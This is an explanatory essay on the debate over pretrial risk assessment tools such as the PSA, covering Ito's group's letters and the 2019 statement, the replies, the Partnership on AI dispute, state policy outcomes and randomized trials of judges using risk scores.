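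Kleinberg and colleagues treat unfairness already present in accurate data as a separate problem. A difference between groups in the data doesn't prove that using the data is discriminatory. Society may still want to correct for past disadvantage, and an algorithm can help by calculating the tradeoffs of each correction. For instance, a university could see how much average grades would change if it admitted more Black students. People would still have to decide whether the change was worth it, and on this point the two sides are closer than they first seem.

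### Mullainathan and Ochigame in the classroom

Mullainathan and Ochigame debated these questions in a course on AI ethics and governance that Ito taught with Jonathan Zittrain. The students had read *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* and a forthcoming paper by Ochigame, "The Illusion of Algorithmic Fairness". According to a summary by teaching assistant Samantha Bates, Ochigame argued that people had tried for centuries to express fairness mathematically, and that each attempt reflected the politics of its time. The class discussed whether the two papers could be reconciled.

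In *Applied Ethical and Governance Challenges in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, his blog posts about the course, Ito concluded from the discussion that researchers should question how a problem has been framed before they try to solve it. For pretrial tools, he thought it made sense to work on fair and accurate predictions if a rearrest reflects the person more than it reflects policing. But he thought the whole system of incarceration was in question if policing was the larger factor.

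That choice seems too stark, because a rearrest can reflect both, in proportions that vary with the crime. Arrests for drug possession depend heavily on where police search, while arrests for murder presumably depend on it much less. Mullainathan agreed to return for a longer conversation with Ito's Humanizing AI in Law group.

### The 2019 statement and the reply

Ito, Ochigame and Zittrain signed *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019), a statement against pretrial tools. The signatories argued that the tools had technical flaws that no technical fix could resolve. The version sent to an Illinois court commission on 30 June 2019 has 18 signatories, and the July release has 27. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement names only two of them, Zittrain and the law professor Martha Minow, who had not signed the Illinois version.

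The psychologist Sarah Desmarais, the law professor Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin replied that July in *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* (2019). They wrote that the statement contained inaccuracies and that researchers should improve the tools instead of rejecting them.

Judges are supposed to consider whether a defendant will flee or seriously harm someone, but the signatories objected that many tools measure something broader. Colorado's tool, for example, counted any new criminal filing, including traffic stops, as a risk to public safety. Some tools also combine missed hearings and new arrests in one score, so a judge can't tell whether the defendant needs a text reminder or an order to stay away from someone. Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin answered that many tools, including the PSA, keep the two risks apart. They are right about the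 PSA, but its score for failure to appear still doesn't distinguish people who forgot a hearing from people who fled.

Few defendants are arrested for a violent crime before trial, even among those the PSA flags for violence. In the data used to build the tool, 92% of the people flagged had no such arrest, compared with 98% of the others. The table applies these rates to 10,000 defendants, assuming for illustration that the tool flags 1,000 of them.

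| | Flagged | Not flagged | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested for a violent crime | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not arrested for a violent crime | 920 | 8,820 | 9,740 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **9,000** | **10,000** |

The signatories wrote that a tool designed to be as accurate as possible would predict that nobody will be violent. By a simple count of errors they are right, since flagging nobody produces 260 errors and using the flag produces 1,100. But this count treats a mistaken flag and a missed violent crime as equally bad.

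Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin replied that the tools estimate relative risk, meaning which defendants are riskier than others. This is also true. The flagged defendants are arrested for violence at four times the rate of the others (8% against 2%), and in the table they make up 10% of defendants but 31% of arrests for violence.

A judge deciding whether to jail someone also needs to know the absolute risk. Jailing everyone with a flag would prevent 80 violent arrests but hold 920 people who would not have had one, or between 11 and 12 people for each arrest prevented. The other 180 arrests would still happen. A judge can't learn any of this from the flag alone, and the signatories cite an experiment in which people guessed more than twice the true reoffending rate for a "moderate-high" risk label. Printing "8%" beside the flag would probably help.

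The signatories also claimed that no current tool can distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's. Citing work by Stephen Hart and David Cooke, they wrote that a reliable prediction for an individual needs a range so wide, such as 20% to 60%, that almost everyone's ranges overlap.

This is the weakest part of the statement, and their own PSA figures count against it. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate *p* among *n* people is:

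*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the 1,000 flagged people in the table, this gives a range of 6.3% to 9.7%, and for the 9,000 others, 1.7% to 2.3%. The ranges are far apart, and more data would make them narrower.

These are averages for groups, and the signatories have a point about individuals. Some of the 1,000 flagged people may have almost no chance of being violent, while others have a much higher one, and the tool can't distinguish between them. More records of the same nine facts wouldn't change that. This limit is a good reason for judges to listen to evidence about the particular defendant, but it doesn't make the two groups equally risky. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) also cites several studies in which tools predicted violent crime before trial much better than chance, although typically fewer than 1%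 to 3% of released people are arrested for it.

The signatories are more convincing when they argue that arrest records are distorted. Fewer than half of reported violent crimes and fewer than a quarter of reported property crimes lead to an arrest, so the records miss most offenders. The records are also uneven by race. *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* cites research finding that Black people at age 27 were 235% more likely than white people to be arrested for marijuana, although the groups used it at similar rates. Police were three times as likely to search Black drivers as white drivers during traffic stops, even though they generally found contraband less often when they searched drivers of colour.

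Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin replied that most tools, including the PSA, rely on convictions and not on arrests. This is only partly right, because the PSA also adds points for a pending charge, and two of its three scores predict new arrests. Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin describe the use of new arrests as a problem with how researchers test the tools, but the PSA's developers chose its factors and weights to predict those arrests. Convictions also begin with an arrest, and the signatories cite evidence that courts convict Black defendants more often than similar white defendants.

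Desmarais and colleagues concede more in their 2021 article, accepting that any assessment based on official records will have some bias, whether a tool or a judge makes it. They recommend that researchers also test the tools against convictions, filed charges or what people report about their own behaviour. Self-reports would come closest to answering Ito's objection because they don't depend on who the police caught, though people may not admit to serious crimes.

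The signatories wrote that most risk assessments are proprietary and that defendants can't inspect them. Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin answered that the questions and scoring rules of most pretrial tools are public. Anyone can look up the PSA's, and the secrecy objection fits COMPAS much better.

Desmarais and colleagues also pointed out that judges without a tool look at the same criminal records, often for only a few minutes, and can see the defendant's race. This is a good argument that distorted data isn't a problem only for algorithms. But it doesn't show that giving judges a score makes them less biased, since a judge who sees the score still sees the defendant. Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin warned that calling the tools fundamentally flawed implied keeping things as they were. But the signatories had urged the Illinois commission to turn to "other reforms", and had not defended cash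 bail or the existing system.

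## What did the group ask of lawmakers, and what followed?

Ito and his colleagues wrote to lawmakers and court officials several times between 2017 and 2019, and their demands grew stronger. In November 2017 they gave Massachusetts legislators a list of conditions for using risk assessment tools. By the summer of 2019, Ito and a different, larger set of researchers were urging states to choose other reforms instead. Neither Massachusetts nor California ended up with a statewide tool, though it is hard to credit the letters for that. Researchers have also tested whether giving judges a score helps.

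### From conditions to rejection

On 27 October 2017 the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill that would have required courts to use a pretrial risk assessment tool. Two weeks later, in *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues (2017) called the bill's treatment of the tools cursory and noted that the bill had a single sentence on eliminating bias. Ito was one of eleven signatories, along with the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork.

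The signatories accepted that the tools "may have a place" in criminal justice and could sometimes do better than existing practice. But they wanted the state to study them first, ideally before the legislature required a tool and at the latest before anyone built or bought one. They set conditions in five areas:

- On bias, the state should choose fairness criteria and write rules for facts that can stand in for race or class, such as housing and employment.
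- On testing, each jurisdiction should compare predictions with results and measure errors by race and gender, and an independent group should oversee the checks.
- On use in court, the state should train everyone who handles the scores, keep records that allow audits, and fund a separate agency to supervise people awaiting trial.
- On types of risk, a tool should distinguish between missing a hearing, fleeing and committing a new crime.
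- On purchasing, the state should consider building its own tool, and should buy only products that it can inspect and improve.

The purchasing condition drew on experience with voting machines. After the disputed 2000 presidential election, local governments bought electronic machines from a few companies. Nearly twenty years later, many of them were stuck in contracts for unreliable machines, and some vendors used intellectual property claims to make audits harder.

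The letter also contained an early version of the argument for studying causes. The signatories asked that judges receive guidance, which the state would update as researchers learned which conditions of release, such as electronic monitoring or weekly meetings, reduce which risks. *Interventions over Predictions* has five authors, all of whom signed the letter.

By February 2018 a committee was combining the Senate and House bills, both of which had provisions on the tools, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Staffers Join Letter to MA Legislators* (2018). In *Follow-up Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues wrote that the right approach was "not a mandate in favor of adoption". They argued that people understood little about the tools' consequences and that courts might find it hard to abandon a tool after adopting it. The group had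 already asked for study before any mandate in its first letter, so its position changed less than the quotation suggests. Ito signed again, but Dwork and Rivest did not.

The signatories of the 2019 statement went much further than those of the 2017 letter, who had treated bias as something the state could reduce with the right criteria. The 2019 signatories wrote that no technical fix could correct distorted data. They also objected that even separate scores for separate risks, which the 2017 signatories had asked for, define flight and danger too broadly.

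The group's position hardened partly because the signatories changed. Only Barabas, Dinakar, Ito and Zittrain, four of the eleven who signed in 2017, also signed the version sent to Illinois. The new signatories included the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. But the four who signed both versions had clearly changed their own request from safeguards to something else.

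### The argument over the Partnership on AI

The Media Lab belonged to the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had founded in 2016. In late 2018, some of Ito's staff clashed with the Partnership over California's Senate Bill 10. The bill, which the governor had signed that August, would have replaced cash bail with a system based on risk assessment tools. In November, the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on the law for the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts.

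Ochigame, who worked in Ito's AI ethics group for 14 months, described what happened next in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). In December 2018 Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the Partnership's draft would make the tools look legitimate. One of them wrote to Ito that the draft presented the tools' faults as technical problems that better data could solve. The four urged Ito to quit the Partnership, and one suggested spending the money on organisations that did more substantial work on criminal justice.

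Ito shared at least some of their concerns. He complained to David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, that "they water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms such as pretrial risk scores. In January 2019 he met Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, and according to Ochigame, they discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". The Media Lab still stayed in the Partnership. Ito, who resigned from MIT in September 2019 over funding from Jeffrey Epstein, did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment. The account is therefore one-sided, although Ochigame quotes from the emails.

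Ochigame argues more broadly that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid laws restricting their products, and that academics such as Ito helped them. Pretrial tools are an awkward example because, as Ochigame acknowledges, none of the major companies in the Partnership sold them. A ban would have done those companies little harm. They had much more at stake in facial recognition.

The 2019 *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, written by the Partnership on AI's staff and member organisations, is also more critical than Ito's complaint suggests. It lists ten requirements for the tools and describes them as largely unfulfilled. It says courts should not detain anyone on a score alone, though they might reasonably use scores to release more people automatically. It also asks policymakers to compare the tools with other possible reforms,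 not just with current practice.

However, the contributors could not agree on whether better tools might one day justify detaining people without an individual hearing. They also presented their list as minimum requirements for "responsible deployment", which left open the possibility of using the tools. Ochigame and the other objectors wanted to rule that out. The report is fairly close to the letter Ito signed in 2017, which also set conditions. It looks watered down mainly in comparison with what his group had come to believe since then.

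### What the states did

Massachusetts did roughly what the February 2018 letter had asked. In April 2018, its legislature passed a law that set up a bail reform commission to study the tools and did not require courts to use one. In its *Final Report of the Special Commission to Evaluate Policies and Procedures* (2019), the commission declined to recommend them "at this time".

The group's main reasons were specific to Massachusetts, where bail exists only to get people back to court and a separate hearing deals with danger. Judges setting bail therefore couldn't have used two of the PSA's three scores. A tool also seemed to have little room to improve on the judges' results. In 2016, judges jailed about 9% of defendants before trial, and 86% of those they released came to every court date. The members were also worried about biased arrest data and secret formulas.

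The commission's report cites neither letter, but commission members heard a presentation by Colin Doyle, who signed the 2019 statement, and took some of their figures from it. This linked the commission to the group, though the case against a risk assessment tool in Massachusetts would have been strong without that link.

Two of the commission's smaller recommendations are closer to Ito's question about why someone missed a court date. The commission asked the state to evaluate a pilot program of text reminders. It also wanted court records to show why a defendant was in default, since the same entry could mean that the person had skipped court, paid a fine late or been in jail in another county.

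The commission also kept cash bail, because the state's highest court had ruled in 2017 that judges must consider what a defendant can afford. WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, reported that the share of defendants held on bail had fallen only from 7.8% to 6.9% since that ruling. Atara Rich-Shea, a commission member who ran a fund that pays small bail amounts, welcomed the decision on risk tools but said the courts' culture had not changed.

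California's S.B. 10 never took effect because the bail industry forced a referendum and voters rejected the law in November 2020. Civil rights groups had also opposed it. Jess Farris of the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California, quoted in Criminal Legal News, warned that the law could increase both detention and racial disparity. But the vote preserved cash bail, which Farris had also called flawed, and it didn't remove the risk tools that many counties already had.

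Illinois, whose court commission received the 2019 statement, ended cash bail in September 2023. Judges there may still use a risk assessment tool, but the law forbids them to detain someone based on the tool alone. That rule is closer to the Partnership's position than to the statement's.

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a national group that works on bail reform, came out against the tools in 2020. Its paper *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* repeated much of the criticism in the 2019 statement and added two points. The first is that only 3% of people released on felony charges miss court and are still missing a year later, so a score for failure to appear mostly measures something other than flight. The second is that no research showed that particular conditions of release suit people with particular scores, although courts routinely use charts that match conditions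 to scores.

Nobody can tell how much the letters from Ito's group at Harvard and MIT influenced the institute's change of mind, because many other critics were making similar arguments. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights organisations, also wanted states to end money bail without adopting risk tools.

The tools are still in use. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score* that dozens of US jurisdictions give judges the PSA for their first decision about release.

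### A trial in Wisconsin

The signatories of the 2019 statement claimed that pretrial tools do not "guarantee or even increase the likelihood of better pretrial outcomes". They pointed out that outcomes had improved in some places that adopted a tool and got worse in others. Even where outcomes improved, other reforms might have been responsible, a problem that a randomised trial avoids.

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial with Harvard's Access to Justice Lab from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. A court commissioner received the PSA scores and a recommendation based on them in only half of first hearings, chosen at random. The commissioner mainly chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a defendant without payment.

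Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. The effect shows in their decisions about people who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrest:

| | Signature bond | Cash bail up to $500 | Higher cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner saw the PSA | 45% | 30% | 25% |
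| Commissioner did not see it | 58% | 19% | 23% |

These decisions had no detectable effect on later outcomes. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. The researchers also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The tool did no measurable harm, although its critics had expected it to make racial inequality worse.

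Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores for failure to appear missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail rarely changes what people do. They estimate that the commissioner's decision changes the behavior of only about 5% of arrested people, who would misbehave after a signature bond but not after, say, a low cash bail.

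If that estimate is right, even a perfect forecast could prevent misconduct by only about 5 people in every 100. A mediocre tool might prevent it by one of those five. The trial could easily have missed an effect that small, because its interim data covered 1,891 cases, and in a sample that size chance alone can shift the difference in new crime by about four percentage points either way. The result is good evidence against a large benefit, but it doesn't rule out a tiny one.

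The second explanation, that bail itself does nothing, supports Ito's group more than the first, that the tool predicts poorly. Developers could respond to poor prediction by building a better tool, but if bail itself does nothing, a better tool won't help and the court needs a different intervention.

### Did the commissioners make better decisions?

Scores might improve decisions even if overall crime rates barely change. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, using the interim data from Dane County. They counted a decision as correct if the commissioner set cash bail for someone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who would not have. This is hard to measure because nobody can see what people given cash bail would have done without it.

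Randomisation gets around this when comparing commissioners who saw the score with those who did not. Take two invented groups of 100 defendants, each with the same unknown number, *N*, who would behave well on a signature bond:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, misbehaved | 20 | 18 |
| Signature bond, behaved well | 55 | 57 |
| Cash bail, would have behaved well | *N* − 55 | *N* − 57 |
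| **Mistakes (first row plus third)** | ***N* − 35** | ***N* − 39** |

Nobody knows *N*, but it cancels out when one total is subtracted from the other, so the score prevented four mistakes. In the real data, commissioners agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 75% when they saw it, but the share of mistakes did not change significantly.

The researchers could also work out limits on how well the PSA would have done alone. Following its recommendations automatically would have produced more mistakes than the commissioners made in predicting missed court dates and violent crime. In particular, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it. This supports letting people overrule the tool, at least in Dane County, where it was generally harsher than the commissioners.

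### When judges overrule the score

In other places the tool was more lenient, and judges often ignored it. Kentucky made risk assessment a required part of bail decisions in 2011. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases there and found that pretrial release rose only slightly, then fell back as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime went up a little. Her study compares outcomes before and after the law, so it can't isolate the effect of the scores as well as a randomized trial can.

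A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) compares Kentucky with Virginia, where judges use risk scores in sentencing. In both states the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants, but judges' decisions barely changed overall. Individual judges varied widely in how closely they followed the scores.

Virginia's judges had a reason to depart from the risk scores. The tool rates young people as riskier because they reoffend more often, but many judges see youth as a reason for mercy. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a study in which these judges at first adjusted their sentences to the scores and later relied on them less. Following the scores strictly would have reduced incarceration, but it would also have slightly increased reoffending and made sentences relatively longer for the young. Whether the judges were wrong to resist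 depends on the purpose of sentencing, which a risk score can't determine.

Other departures are mistakes. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm when they used their own judgment. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address does little to predict whether someone will misbehave. With only 62 judges, the finding is suggestive at best, but it could help explain why discretion improves decisions in some courts and worsens them in others.

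The largest of these trials with available results took place in four Utah counties, where Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests. Judges made the initial decision from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer, and whether a file included the PSA was random. The tool's recommendations were much more lenient than the judges' decisions. Of the people it recommended releasing without cash bail, judges released about 20% on those terms when they didn't see the recommendation and 28% when they did. So the PSA changed decisions, but judges still required cash from most of these people.

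Imai and colleagues argue that risk scores measure the wrong thing, even when judges follow them. They divide defendants into four groups by how cash bail would affect whether they are arrested again. The first group would not be arrested again with or without bail, and the second would be arrested again either way. Bail would prevent a new arrest in the third group and cause one in the fourth, perhaps because defendants lost their jobs while in jail. A risk score doesn't show which group a defendant belongs to.

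Their alternative, a "triage score", would estimate how likely a defendant is to belong to each group, and a court would decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake. This is close to what Ito and his co-authors asked for in 2018, although it still relies on prediction. Imai and colleagues have developed statistical methods for evaluating such a system but have not yet built a triage score for a court to use.
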